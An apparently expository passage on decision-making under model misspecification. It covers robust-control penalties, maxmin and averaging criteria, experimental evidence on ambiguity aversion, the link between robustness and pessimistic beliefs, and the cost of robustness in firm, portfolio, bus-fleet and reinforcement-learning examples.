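V = min over q in Q of { −λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)] }.

This formula contains no unstructured models, so the agent never has to list them. Adding mixtures of structured models to Q changes nothing.

The other case uses the Gini index, half the average squared gap between p/q and 1 when q generates the data. The result is a mean-variance rule,

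V = min over q in Q of { E_q[u] − Var_q(u)/(2λ) }.

This expression is exact for the Gini index as long as the action's best outcome is not too far above its average, whereas for relative entropy it was only an approximation, good for large λ. Under the 0.4 model, the bet on tails breaks even at almost the same λ with either measure (2.4 with the Gini index and 2.47 with relative entropy).

The condition on the best outcome matters because mean-variance rules can rank a larger payoff below a smaller one. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.01 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99. At λ = 10 the formula values it at about −4, although its holder can't lose anything. The Gini criterion itself values the ticket at about 0.05. The formula is wrong here because it allows an adversary to push the chance of winning below zero.

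### Averaging over the models

Caution makes the agent judge each action by the structured model that is worst for it, however implausible that model has become. Without this axiom, the agent can combine its robust values in any way that never lowers the total when one of them rises. The Bayesian variant takes their average:

Σ μ(q) × { −λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)] }.

Lanzani uses this criterion to study learning. The weights μ(q) need a new interpretation, because an agent that thinks all its models are wrong can't treat μ(q) as the probability that q is true. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret it as the probability that q is the best fit to the truth, which makes sense whether or not Q contains the truth.

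*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* also gives a version of the rule with two separate parameters, λ and ξ, where ξ controls aversion to ambiguity in the same way as the curvature of φ. The rule approaches the worst-case criterion as ξ falls to zero and the average of robust values as ξ grows. When both parameters are very large, it becomes ordinary Bayesian expected utility. If caution holds, by contrast, aversion to ambiguity is always at its maximum and only λ can vary. The paper leaves a full set of axioms for the two-parameter version to later work. *Misspecification Averse Preferences* (2025) supplies axioms for a general class of preferences in which one can compare two people's aversion to ambiguity separately from their aversion to misspecification. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) also separates the agent's perception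 of ambiguity, its attitude to ambiguity and its fear of misspecification.

### The coin before and after the data

In the coin game, the two doubts lead to different behaviour at different times. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.6 and Q is {0.4, 0.9}. Agents that use weights start with one half on each model, and every agent drops a model once the data have made it negligible compared with the other.

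| Criterion | Before any data | After many tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | heads | tails |
| Maxmin over Q | stays out | tails |
| Smooth ambiguity, ξ = 0.2 | stays out | tails |
| Average of robust values, λ = 2 | heads | stays out |
| Worst robust value, λ = 2 | stays out | stays out |

At the start, the expected-utility agent values the bet on heads at 0.3. The maxmin agent values it at −0.2, its expected utility under the 0.4 model, and values the bet on tails at −0.8, so it makes neither bet. After a few hundred tosses, the 0.9 model has almost no weight. With effectively one model left, there is no ambiguity to make the agents cautious, and the first three all make the naive learner's losing bet on tails.

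The two agents that doubt the 0.4 model don't bet, because their λ is below the break-even penalty of 2.47. With a higher λ, they too would bet on tails. The agent that averages robust values also earns money at the start. It values the bet on heads at 0.13 and keeps earning until the 0.4 model's weight passes about 0.62.

A maxmin agent that never dropped a model would stay out forever and so avoid the loss. But it would stay out because of the 0.9 model, which the data have nearly ruled out. If Q had contained only the 0.4 model, the same agent would have bet on tails from the first round.

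### Do people distinguish the two doubts?

Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, in *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023), tested whether people treat ambiguity and misspecification differently. They asked 125 students at Bocconi University to value bets on the colour of a card from a deck of red and black cards. Each student chose the colour to bet on and could win €20. For each bet, the students made twelve choices between the bet and a sure amount, which revealed how much the bet was worth to them. The experimenters described the piles from which the deck would come in several ways:

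- compound risk: half the decks are all black and half are all red
- ambiguity: every deck is all black or all red, in unknown proportions
- misspecification: at least half the decks are all black or all red, in unknown proportions, and the rest may have some other composition

A second set of bets used decks that were 25 or 75 per cent black instead of the pure decks. A colleague who was not in the room had prepared all the decks, and the students could inspect them afterwards.

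With the pure decks, students valued the bet €1.11 less under ambiguity than under compound risk, and a further €0.50 less under misspecification. With the 25 and 75 per cent decks the two differences were €0.50 and €0.37, and the last was only weakly significant. The headline averages are 8.4 per cent of the expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and another 5.3 per cent to avoid misspecification, but the combined premium is 10.5 per cent. (The figures do not add up, apparently because some answers were missing and each average uses all the answers available for it.)

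Aydogan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 actuaries at a conference in Berlin and online with 740 students, each of whom saw only one of the three kinds of pile. The actuaries could win €200, but only one in ten received a payment. The combined premium was 13.1 per cent for the actuaries and 11.2 per cent online. Neither group minded compound risk on average, so confusion about two-stage draws is unlikely to explain the result. However, about 20 per cent of the original students did not make these distinctions, and their choices fitted plain expected utility.

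The pure decks provide the stronger test. The worst deck for a student who has bet on black is all red, and the list under ambiguity already includes it. Adding decks with other compositions can't make the worst case worse, so a student who followed maxmin over the possible decks would not pay to avoid the added decks. If anything, mixed decks should reassure someone who dislikes a wide spread of models, because they lie between the two extremes. Students still paid to avoid them, which is evidence of a separate aversion to an incomplete list, though some of this aversion may be a dislike of vague descriptions.

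The results give less support to cautious criteria. In the pure-deck bets, the student has no chance of winning under the worst structured model, so both maxmin over Q and the full 2025 criterion value these bets at zero. The students valued the ambiguous pure-deck bet only €1.18 below a bet on a deck that they knew to be half black and half red. An average over models fits their valuations much better than a minimum. This suggests that few people would accept the criterion that Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues propose, but it does not refute the criterion, because they offer it as advice and not as a description of behaviour.

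### Who chooses the models and the distance?

The theory takes Q as given, just as a policy-maker takes the existing climate models as given. The choice of Q matters a great deal under the worst-case criterion because the adversary can use any model in Q without penalty, so adding a model can only lower an action's value or leave it unchanged. An agent with Q = {0.4} and little fear of misspecification bets on tails, but it stays out if someone persuades it to add 0.9. Anyone who can add a model to Q can therefore block an action. The requirement that structured models have a substantive justification limits this power, but the axioms don't specify what counts as a justification. Averaging reduces the problem because the agent can give an implausible model a small weight.

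The choice of distance is also open. Relative entropy ignores payoffs, as the bet on tails showed, whereas Grünwald stresses in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses* that a wrong model can be adequate for one prediction task and grossly inadequate for another. He was commenting on *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, in which Watson and Holmes (2016) test how stable the best action is when the true model may lie anywhere in a relative-entropy neighbourhood of the approximating one. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, question whether such neighbourhoods are the right way to describe robustness. In the 2025 theory the agent's preferences determine c, but someone who comes to the theory for advice and doesn't yet have those preferences still has to choose a distance.

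### Would a larger set do the same job?

An agent that fears the truth lies outside Q could add more models to Q. Robert and Rousseau favour doing this with a nonparametric prior, which spreads its weight over a very wide range of distributions. Watson and Holmes also consider such a prior, centred on the approximating model, as a way to average over possible errors. This works for the coin, because a prior over every possible chance of heads would soon lead the agent to 0.6 and to the profitable bet. No amount of doubt about the 0.4 model could lead it there.

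But few real problems have a single unknown number. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) point out in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that an agent that knew exactly how its model was wrong would repair it, but one that allows for too many kinds of error may be able to say little of value about the decision. An agent that uses maxmin over all possible coins, for example, rejects every bet on heads or tails. The penalty avoids this because it lets the adversary use any distribution but grows with the distribution's distance from the agent's model.

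For any one decision, enlarging Q suitably can lead to the same choice as the penalty. With Q = {0.4} and λ = 2, the penalized agent declines a bet on tails at full stakes, and so does a maxmin agent whose set includes all chances of heads from 0.3 to 0.55. But the maxmin agent declines the bet at any size, whereas the penalized agent accepts it up to about 0.81 of the original stakes.

Greater care with larger stakes can fail when small decisions add up, though it seems sensible for a single decision. Suppose the penalized agent is offered a thousand tosses at half stakes, all agreed in advance. Without discounting, it values the package at about 39 and accepts, but if the chance of heads is 0.6, it will lose 100 on average. To make the agent take that loss into account, the adversary would have to distort every toss, and the penalty for a thousand distortions is 162. An agent that had included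 0.6 in Q would have declined. An agent should therefore include in Q the errors that it can name and that would persist, and rely on the penalty only for errors that it cannot name.

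## Robust choice as Bayesian choice under a pessimistic belief

A robust agent turns down some bets that its own model favours. An ordinary expected-utility agent with a more pessimistic model would turn down many of the same bets, and under fairly general conditions the two agents make exactly the same choices. This raises the question of whether fear of misspecification is anything more than pessimism. The answer affects what economists can learn from a cautious agent's choices. The economist Christopher Sims has used the link with pessimism to argue against robust policy.

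### The minimax argument

After the agent takes action a, the adversary chooses a model p to minimise J(a, p) = E_p[u(a)] + λR(p||q). Moving second is normally an advantage, so the agent would do at least as well if the adversary had to commit to a model first.

A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order makes no difference. J must be convex in p, which always holds, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities and relative entropy is convex. The agent's options must also form a convex set. Whenever actions a and b are available, so is an action that yields at least half the utility of a plus half the utility of b in every outcome, and likewise for other proportions. With some technical conditions, such as continuity, it follows that

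max over a of min over p of J(a, p) = min over p of max over a of J(a, p).

Call this common value V. Let a* be the robust action and p* the model that the adversary would choose if it moved first. Then

V = min over p of J(a*, p) ≤ J(a*, p*) ≤ max over a of J(a, p*) = V.

Both ends of the chain equal V, so J(a*, p*) = V. Hence a* maximises J(a, p*). The penalty λR(p*||q) is the same for every action, so a* also maximises E_p*[u(a)] and is the best choice for an expected-utility agent who believes p*. The first equality shows that p* is the worst-case model for a*.

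Suppose the reference model puts the chance of heads at 0.4, λ is 2, and the agent may stake any amount up to 1. Its best choice is to stake about 0.41 on tails, which has a robust value of 0.041. At that stake, the coin is exactly fair under the worst-case model. An expected-utility agent who believed the coin was fair would be indifferent among all stakes, including zero, so the robust choice is optimal under the pessimistic belief but not uniquely optimal.

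Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, apply the argument to decisions made over time, which requires an extra step. The adversary's distortions depend on the state of the economy, which the agent's actions affect, whereas a Bayesian takes the model as given. They therefore let the distortions depend on a copy of the state that starts at the same value but that the agent cannot influence. If the agent behaves optimally, the copy and the real state stay equal.

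### Options that the agent cannot mix

The convexity premise matters. Let the reference model be a fair coin and let κ be 0.1. The agent must bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails, or pay 0.01 to avoid betting. Each bet has a robust value of

−10 log[(e^0.1 + e^(−0.1))/2] ≈ −0.05,

so the agent pays. No belief about the coin makes this optimal at the same utility. If the chance of heads is h, the bet on heads is worth 2h − 1 and the bet on tails 1 − 2h. One of these is always at least 0, so an expected-utility agent would never pay to avoid both.

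If the agent can also bet half on heads and half on tails, this hedge yields 0 however the coin lands. The adversary cannot reduce its value, so the agent prefers it to paying. The hedge is also optimal for a Bayesian agent who believes the coin is fair, so the robust choice is again a Bayesian choice.

The agent can get the same protection by tossing a second coin to decide which bet to make if the adversary has to choose its model before that toss and cannot distort it. The randomised bet is then worth 0 under every model. If the adversary can wait to see which side the agent has bet on, the bet is again worth −0.05. Many practical choices don't allow mixing at all. For example, a firm must either merge with a rival or not, whereas a central bank can set an interest rate between two others.

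### Greater risk aversion

The agent that pays 0.01 does have a Bayesian explanation if its utility is allowed to change. Ranking actions by −λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)] gives the same order as ranking them by

E_q[v], where v = −exp(−u/λ).

This is ordinary expected utility for an agent who trusts q completely and whose utility function v is more concave than u. In the example, v is −1.001 for paying, and its expected value is −1.005 for each bet.

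*Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) points out that Epstein, Zin and Weil had used the same transformation with no connection to robustness. According to *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (2010), Tallarini interpreted the transformation as enhanced risk aversion, while Barillas, Hansen and Sargent stressed that it also describes an agent who guards against a worst-case model.

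For a consumer with logarithmic utility, u = log c, the conversion gives v = −c^(−κ), which has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1 + κ. Over many periods, a permanent change in consumption counts 1/(1 − β) times as much as a change in one period, so the coefficient becomes 1 + κ/(1 − β). With β = 0.995 and λ = 5.98, this gives the figure of about 34 from the calibration to American consumption. The macroeconomist Robert Lucas had been sceptical of coefficients as high as Tallarini's, and according to QuantEcon, his scepticism led Barillas, Hansen and Sargent to ask whether such coefficients really measure doubt.

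To tell the two explanations apart, an observer needs a second source of uncertainty whose odds the agent doesn't doubt. Suppose the agent can bet on either the coin or a machine that it knows wins half the time. The robust agent values the machine bet at 0 and the coin bet at −0.05, so it would pay up to 0.05 to switch from the coin to the machine. An agent that believes the coin is fair and is merely more risk averse would be indifferent between the two bets. The observer can also estimate λ from the robust agent's difference in values, which for small bets is roughly the variance divided by 2λ.

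Strzalecki's 2011 axioms for multiplier preferences use a setting with both kinds of uncertainty. He starts from variational preferences, a wider family in which the adversary's penalty need not be relative entropy, and adds the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. It requires that if two actions give the same result in some event, their ranking does not depend on what that result is. Within this family, only multiplier preferences satisfy both this principle and a technical continuity condition.

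### More patience

Doubt can also look like a different attitude to the future. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, studied a consumer who saves against uncertain income. QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* restates their result with a proof. The consumer's utility is −(c − b)², where b is a target level of consumption, and the gross interest rate is 1/β. With this utility, only the average of future income affects her plan, so ordinary income risk gives her no reason to save more. Fear of misspecification gives her a reason to save more because the adversary can lower that average.

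A lower discount factor would make her save less. The two effects cancel exactly if the discount factor falls from β to

β̂ = β − 2κα²β/(1 − β),

where α² is the variance of the unexpected change in consumption each period. In QuantEcon's example β is 0.95 and α² is about 0.0227. With κ = 0.025, a doubting consumer whose discount factor is 0.928 saves exactly as much, after every history of income, as a trusting consumer whose discount factor is 0.95. No record of income, consumption and investment could distinguish them. The masking has a limit, because beyond κ ≈ 0.055 the adversary can make the consumer's losses infinite and the robust problem has no solution. At that limit the matching discount factor is β², or about 0.90.

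QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* uses the theorem to build economies of consumers who disagree about the process behind their incomes but behave identically. These consumers would still value risky assets differently, so asset prices can help distinguish doubt from patience, though they may not distinguish doubt from risk aversion.

### Should anyone hold the worst-case belief?

If a robust policy is also the best policy for someone who believes p*, it seems fair to ask whether p* is a sensible belief. Sims argued in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) that central banks should ask this. He regarded minimax methods as a shortcut for generating beliefs that a policymaker might not have considered. He thought the policymaker should compare these beliefs with a direct assessment and discard them if they "obviously make no sense".

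The implied beliefs are odd because they depend on the payoffs. With a fair coin as the reference model and κ = 0.1, an agent acts as if the chance of heads were 0.45 when it has bet on heads and 0.55 when it has bet on tails.

Sims also warned that an agent that applies maxmin afresh to each of a series of choices may behave in a way that no single prior explains, and may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. For example, an agent that holds a bet of 1 on the coin landing heads and a bet of 1 on tails can neither gain nor lose. If it judges each bet separately, it will pay 0.01 to get rid of each and lose 0.02 for nothing. But a risk-averse expected-utility agent that judged its bets separately would make the same mistake, and either agent avoids it by considering the two bets together.

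Sims's more basic complaint was that maxmin violates the sure-thing principle, and that most policymakers would change their behaviour if shown the consequences. This applies to maxmin over a set of models, including the version of robust control that gives the adversary an entropy budget, but not to the penalty version with a single reference model, which satisfies the principle by Strzalecki's axioms.

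Hansen and Sargent agree that the worst-case belief deserves inspection, but they do not claim that the agent confidently holds it. It depends on the agent's utility and available actions because its purpose is to test those actions. In a 2005 interview with Evans and Honkapohja, Sargent said one can find a prior that rationalises the agent's choices after the fact but not in advance, because the agent fears too many errors to put a prior over them. Sargent thought Sims objected because Sims saw large practical gains in staying within Savage's framework.

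A more specific answer to the charge of absurdity is to choose λ by detection errors, because a pessimistic belief is hard to call absurd if the data can't reliably reject it. In Hansen and Sargent's small model of monetary policy, for example, a statistician with 147 observations would still confuse the model with its worst case a quarter of the time at one of the robust settings.

Without such a limit, the implied beliefs can be lopsided. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, computed a minimax policy across four models used at the European Central Bank and derived the priors that would justify it. These priors strongly favour one model. That belief isn't absurd, since the bank uses the model, but a policymaker who consults four models probably doesn't hold it.

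Hansen and Sargent's reply deals well with beliefs that shift with the payoffs but is weaker against Sims's last objection, which concerns errors the adversary never considers. A policy robust to minor errors may give false reassurance about major ones. The monetary studies Sims reviewed examined small departures from linear approximations but assumed answers to questions he thought much more important, such as whether inflation has lasting effects on output and whether a central bank could lose control of deflation once interest rates approach zero.

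A richer reference model helps somewhat, though someone still has to build it. Christensen lets the reference model for consumption growth combine several forecasting models, with weights that vary with the state of the economy. The worst-case model then makes very poor growth much more likely in bad times than in good times, whereas simple linear reference models often produce the same distortion at all times.

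### Inferring beliefs from caution

Suppose an observer learns that an agent evaluates a bet on tails as if the chance of heads were 0.6. The agent may trust a model that puts the chance at 0.6. Or its reference model may be a fair coin, with κ ≈ 0.203, or a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads, with κ ≈ 0.405. Christensen proves that, more generally, in dynamic models even an observer who knows the worst-case model exactly can't recover both the reference model and the agent's preferences. If the observer can fix the reference model from other evidence, such as data on the economy or surveys of forecasts, they can recover the preference parameters, at least locally.

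Agents with different interests can also look as if they hold different beliefs, as Sargent pointed out in the interview with Evans and Honkapohja. Two traders may share the same model of a coin and doubt it equally, but if one gains from heads and the other from tails, each will seem to expect the side on which they lose.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues do not try to solve this problem. They treat detecting an agent's concern about misspecification from its behaviour as a separate exercise, and suggest that work by Denti and Pomatto may be useful for it.

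A few well-chosen bets can reveal more about an agent than a long record of cautious choices. Suppose the agent is offered three bets in turn, first on a machine with known odds of one half, then on a coin landing heads, then on the coin landing tails. Each bet wins 1 or loses 0.95. With a fair coin as its reference model and κ = 0.1, the robust agent accepts the machine bet, which is worth 0.025, but values each coin bet at about −0.02 and declines both. A Bayesian with the same utility and a fixed pessimistic belief would accept at least one coin bet, because the values of the two add up to 0.05 whatever probability it gives to heads. An agent that was merely risk averse and thought the coin fair would treat all three bets alike. Accepting the machine bet and declining both coin bets therefore shows that the agent distrusts its probabilities for the coin, but not whether it is unsure which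 of its models is right or doubts them all.

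## What robustness costs when the model is right

If the coin in the last example really is fair, each coin bet that the robust agent declines would have earned it 0.025 on average. The naive action is by definition the best one under the reference model q, so an agent that chooses anything else loses by it whenever q is right. The price of robustness is this loss,

E_q[u(a₀)] − E_q[u(a_κ)],

where a₀ is the best action for an agent that trusts q and a_κ is the robust action at concern κ.

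### A firm that doubts its profit margin

Suppose a firm chooses an output a. Each unit earns an uncertain margin y, and producing a units costs a²/2, so utility is ay − a²/2. In the reference model, y is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. A firm that trusts the model maximises a − a²/2, so it produces 1 unit and expects a utility of 0.5.

With normal payoffs, the robust value is exactly the mean of utility minus κ/2 times its variance. The variance is a², so the robust firm maximises

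a − a²/2 − κa²/2,

and produces 1/(1+κ). This is also the mean margin in its worst-case model. The price of robustness is κ²/(2(1+κ)²).

| Concern κ | Output | Expected utility if the mean is 1 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 1.5 | Variance of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.496 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.06 |

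At κ = 0.1 the firm loses 0.004 of a possible 0.5, and at κ = 1 it loses 0.125, or a quarter. If the true mean is 0.5, the firm with κ = 1 earns 0.125 more than the naive firm. If the true mean is 1.5, it earns 0.375 less. Caution insures the firm against a lower margin than it expected, but reduces what it earns from a higher one. A firm can be too cautious even when its fear is justified. With a true mean of 0.5, it earns less at κ = 3 than at κ = 1.

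The robust firm's advantage over the naive firm falls linearly as the true mean rises, and for κ = 1 it reaches zero at a mean of 0.75. If the mean is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the robust firm earns 0.125 less than the naive firm on average, the same shortfall as when the model is right. In exchange, its results vary less, from 0.125 to 0.625 instead of from 0 to 1. A firm that cares only about its average result over possible errors should choose robustness only if it has reason to think that its model is too optimistic.

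### Why a little caution is cheap

The loss at κ = 0.1 is small because expected utility is nearly flat around its maximum. The same holds for any smooth choice. Let c be the curvature of expected utility at a₀ (minus its second derivative), and let s be the rate at which the variance of utility falls as the agent moves away from a₀ in the safer direction. A small move of size d costs cd²/2 in expected utility and removes sd of variance. For small κ the robust value is approximately the mean minus κ/2 times the variance, so the agent picks d to maximise κsd/2 − cd²/2. The solution is d = κs/(2c), and therefore

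- loss in expected utility ≈ κ²s²/(8c)
- reduction in variance ≈ κs²/(2c)

The loss is κ/4 times the reduction in variance. Halving κ halves the protection but quarters the price.

Variance matters here because a model error with small relative entropy η can lower expected utility by at most about √(2η) standard deviations of utility. For the firm, a drop of w in the mean margin lowers expected utility by w times output, so cutting output by a tenth cuts the loss by a tenth.

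Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove that the pattern holds for concave rewards when the reference model is the agent's own sample of n observations. In that case, robustness also has a further effect on the mean, proportional to κ/n, which can be positive or negative. Decisions fitted to small samples vary around the best one, which lowers the average reward, and caution may reduce that variation. In their logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, a κ of 0.2 raised the average log-likelihood on resampled data by 1.1 per cent and cut its variance by about 33 per cent. Such gains in the average are small and vanish as the sample grows.

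Their other main example is an investor who must divide her money among ten industry portfolios using only 50 months of returns. A κ of 3 cut the estimated variance of her utility by 42 per cent and lowered her expected utility by 0.07 per cent. That percentage makes the loss look smaller than it is, because her utility is −exp(−return), which stays close to −1 whatever happens. The loss is equivalent to giving up a sure return of about 0.07 percentage points a month, or a little over 0.8 points a year. Investors would notice that, though many would consider the protection worth it.

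In an all-or-nothing choice, by contrast, the loss comes all at once. An agent whose reference model gives heads a chance of 0.4 loses nothing by being cautious until κ reaches 0.405, when it gives up the bet on tails and its whole expected gain of 0.2. The loss is still limited, because the robust agent switches to a safer action only if that action has a higher robust value. For small κ, the loss therefore cannot exceed about κ/2 times the reduction in variance. For the coin this limit is about 0.19, close to the actual loss.

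### The cost of feeling doubt

Economists often report a much larger figure, the amount a doubting agent would pay to be sure of its model. At κ = 0.1, the firm's robust value is about 0.455, so it would pay 0.045 to learn that its model is right, which is eleven times the price of robustness. For small κ, the amount it would pay grows in proportion to κ, while the price of robustness grows in proportion to κ².

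A person may be willing to give up a lot to remove her doubts about a model even if acting on them loses her nothing when the model is right. In the calibration by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent that QuantEcon reproduces, the American consumer would give up 8.7 per cent of her consumption to remove her doubts. But the model takes the path of consumption as given, so her doubts affect asset prices and her opinion of her prospects without changing how much she consumes. Ellison and Sargent (2015), in *Welfare Cost of Business Cycles with Idiosyncratic Consumption Risk and a Preference for Robustness*, find that fear of misspecification lowers welfare more for people who already face uninsured risks of their own, where welfare is again judged by the doubting person. Such figures are useful for deciding how much to spend on better models, but they cannot show whether a robust policy loses much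 when the existing model is right.

### How large should the set be?

An agent that uses maxmin over a set of distributions, instead of a penalty, must choose the size of the set. A common choice is a confidence set that contains the true distribution with a probability of 90, 95 or 99 per cent. Gotoh and colleagues calculated that these sets would give the investor the same portfolios as κ values of 55, 58 and 63, whereas a κ between 2 and 5 seemed reasonable to them from the trade-off between mean and variance. In three later 50-month periods, the portfolios from the confidence sets had a low variance but a substantially lower expected utility.

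Tuning κ to maximise average performance on resampled data, as machine learning practitioners do with similar parameters, leads to the opposite mistake. For the investor it selects κ = 0 and so no protection at all. Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting the mean against the variance:

1. Draw many new samples from the data, with replacement.
2. Find the robust decision in each sample for a range of values of κ.
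3. Evaluate these decisions on the original data, and average the results for each κ.
4. Stop raising κ where further reductions in variance become expensive.

Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, test how the size of the set affects decisions with lasting consequences. The manager of a bus fleet decides every month whether to maintain a bus, at a cost that rises with its mileage, or replace its engine. He does not know the distribution of monthly mileage and estimates it from data. The robust manager considers every distribution within a certain relative entropy of the estimate and fears heavy use, so he replaces engines later. When the odometer reads 75,000 miles, he chooses maintenance 43 per cent of the time if he uses a 95 per cent confidence set, compared with 25 per cent if he trusts the estimate.

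If mileage actually follows the worst distribution in the 95 per cent set, the trusting manager does about 14 per cent worse than he expected. Caution could not have prevented all of this loss, since heavier use is expensive under any policy. A manager with a 50 per cent set does better than the trusting one only if the true process is at least as bad as the worst case in a 20 per cent set. For a manager with a 95 per cent set to do better, the true process must be at least as bad as the worst case in a 50 per cent set.

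Blesch and Eisenhauer then ask which confidence level a manager should adopt before seeing any data. They take a grid of possible mileage distributions, draw 100 samples of 55 observations from each, and simulate the policies that result. The best level depends on how one adds up performance over the grid:

- highest minimum performance: 0.36
- smallest maximum regret (the shortfall from what the manager could have achieved if he had known the distribution): 0.1
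- highest average, with equal weight on every distribution: 0

Even a manager who cares only about the worst case should use a set about a seventh as large, in relative entropy, as the 95 per cent set. For a manager who cares about the average, the best size is zero. This agrees with the firm's example, where caution did not help if good and bad errors were equally likely.

Both studies measure the loss from estimating a distribution from too little data, which is a problem of ambiguity. A confidence level accounts for sampling error, but not for the possibility that next year's buses will run on different routes. An agent that fears such changes may reasonably want a larger set than these results suggest, but it cannot justify the size with a conventional confidence level.

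### Why boxes overcharge

The shape of the set can matter more than the confidence level. The simplest shape is a box, which gives each uncertain quantity its own interval and allows them all to take their worst values at once. Suppose a firm has 100 contracts, each of which may cost up to 1 more or less than its estimate. Protection against the whole box requires a reserve of 100. But if the errors are independent and average zero, the chance that the total overrun exceeds 31 is below 1 per cent, by Hoeffding's inequality. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a budget of uncertainty, which limits how many quantities can take their worst values together. In this example, a budget of 31 contracts would be enough to keep the risk of exceeding the reserve below 1 per cent.

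A confidence set can be too conservative for a similar reason. Suppose the firm with the uncertain margin sells 100 products and has estimated each mean margin as 1, from 100 independent observations with a known standard deviation of 1. It wants 95 per cent confidence. It can give each mean its own interval, wide enough that all 100 intervals contain their true means at once. It can also use a ball, which limits the combined size of the errors, or a smaller ball that is just large enough to protect its estimate of total profit.

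| Set | Drop in each mean in the worst case | Price of robustness, as a share of the best expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.347 | 12% |
| Ball for all 100 means | 0.111 | 1.2% |
| Ball for total profit | 0.020 | 0.04% |

At the same nominal confidence, the box costs about 300 times as much as the smallest set. The box protects the firm against being wrong about every product in the same direction, which is very unlikely if the errors are independent. The large ball protects it against many combinations of errors that would barely affect total profit. This helps explain why the confidence sets in the portfolio study lead to extreme caution. They must allow for errors in the probability of each of the 50 months in the sample, although the investor cares only about how those errors combine in her own portfolio.

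The saving depends on the errors being independent, and in a misspecified model they often aren't. If the firm has overlooked a coming recession, all 100 margins may fall to 0.7 together. With the box, the firm then earns 0.244 per product, almost the best possible 0.245. With the smallest ball it earns 0.206, hardly more than the 0.200 it would earn with no protection. A firm that saves money by assuming independent errors should therefore consider separately whether one mistake in its model could affect everything at once.

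In decisions over time, a box often comes from an assumption called rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the probabilities separately for every situation and action. The bus manager's problem uses this assumption. In the simulations, one mileage distribution applies to all buses, but the adversary may pick a different one for each odometer reading. Blesch and Eisenhauer accept this mismatch because problems with linked errors are generally intractable, but it makes the manager more cautious.

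### Extra data

Robustness may also require more data. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) study an agent that learns from a simulator. The agent can sample what happens after any action in any state as many times as it likes. It seeks a policy whose worst-case value is close to the best achievable when an adversary can change the simulator's probabilities for each state and action within a set of size σ.

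The number of samples needed to learn a robust policy depends on how the agent measures the distance between distributions. With total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, learning the robust policy never takes more samples than learning the ordinary one, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. If the discount factor is 0.99 and σ is 0.1, it takes about a tenth as many. An adversary that can divert a tenth of the probability to the worst state at every step makes rewards more than about ten steps ahead count for little, so the agent has less to learn. But a policy that neglects the distant future may earn less if the simulator is right.

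Shi and colleagues find that robustness can require far more samples under the χ² divergence, which is twice the Gini index. With the same discount factor and σ = 1, the agent needs about 100 times as many as an ordinary learner. Under this divergence, the adversary can greatly increase the probability of a rare event, for example from one in 10,000 to about 1 per cent, roughly the square root of the original figure. In 10,000 draws the agent might see the event never, once or three times, and its estimate of the worst-case probability would then be 0, 1 or 1.8 per cent. Under total variation, the same sampling errors would change that estimate by no more than 0.03 percentage points.

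## Updating beliefs and doubt from data

Robustness is worthwhile only if the model is wrong enough, and an agent's own data are evidence of how wrong it is. After a thousand tosses with 600 heads, the agent should trust the 0.4 model less than it did at the start. The criteria described so far don't produce this loss of trust. Most keep the penalty λ fixed, and the method that ties λ to detection errors makes the agent more confident as tosses accumulate. An agent that learns has to revise both the weights on its models and its concern κ that all of them are misspecified.

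### What the weights mean

Lanzani, like Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, treats a model's weight as the probability that the model is the best fit to the truth. An agent that thinks all its models are wrong would assign zero probability to any of them being true, and no observation could change that.

In the coin example, the 0.4 model has a lower relative entropy than the 0.9 model whenever the true chance of heads is below about 0.688. A weight of 0.9 on the 0.4 model therefore means a 90 per cent belief that the chance of heads is below about 0.688, which may well be true even though the 0.4 model is false.

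Bayes' rule within Q does not quite suit this interpretation, because it multiplies each weight by the probability that the data would have if the model were exactly right. For example, an agent that considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely initially gives the 0.4 model a 69 per cent probability of being the better fit. This rises to 76 per cent after ten tosses with six heads, and to 97 per cent after a hundred tosses with sixty heads. An agent that starts with the same 69 per cent but updates within Q reaches 96 per cent after the ten tosses, and odds of about 22 billion to one after the hundred. Both agents end up with the same answer, as Berk's theorem implies, but the second becomes certain much too quickly.

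### Worst cases that never improve

Worst-case criteria tend to have the opposite fault, in that they respond too little to data. Maxmin over Q puts no weights on the models for data to update, and within each model of the coin, the chance of heads is the same on every toss. The worst case is therefore the same after a thousand tosses as before the first.

An agent can instead hold a set of priors over Q and update each one by Bayes' rule. Suppose the weight its priors give to the 0.9 model ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. After ten typical tosses, the range falls to between 0.01 and 0.47, and after a hundred, even the highest weight is negligible. But if the set also includes a prior that is certain of the 0.9 model, Bayes' rule leaves that prior unchanged, so the agent must guard against the 0.9 model forever.

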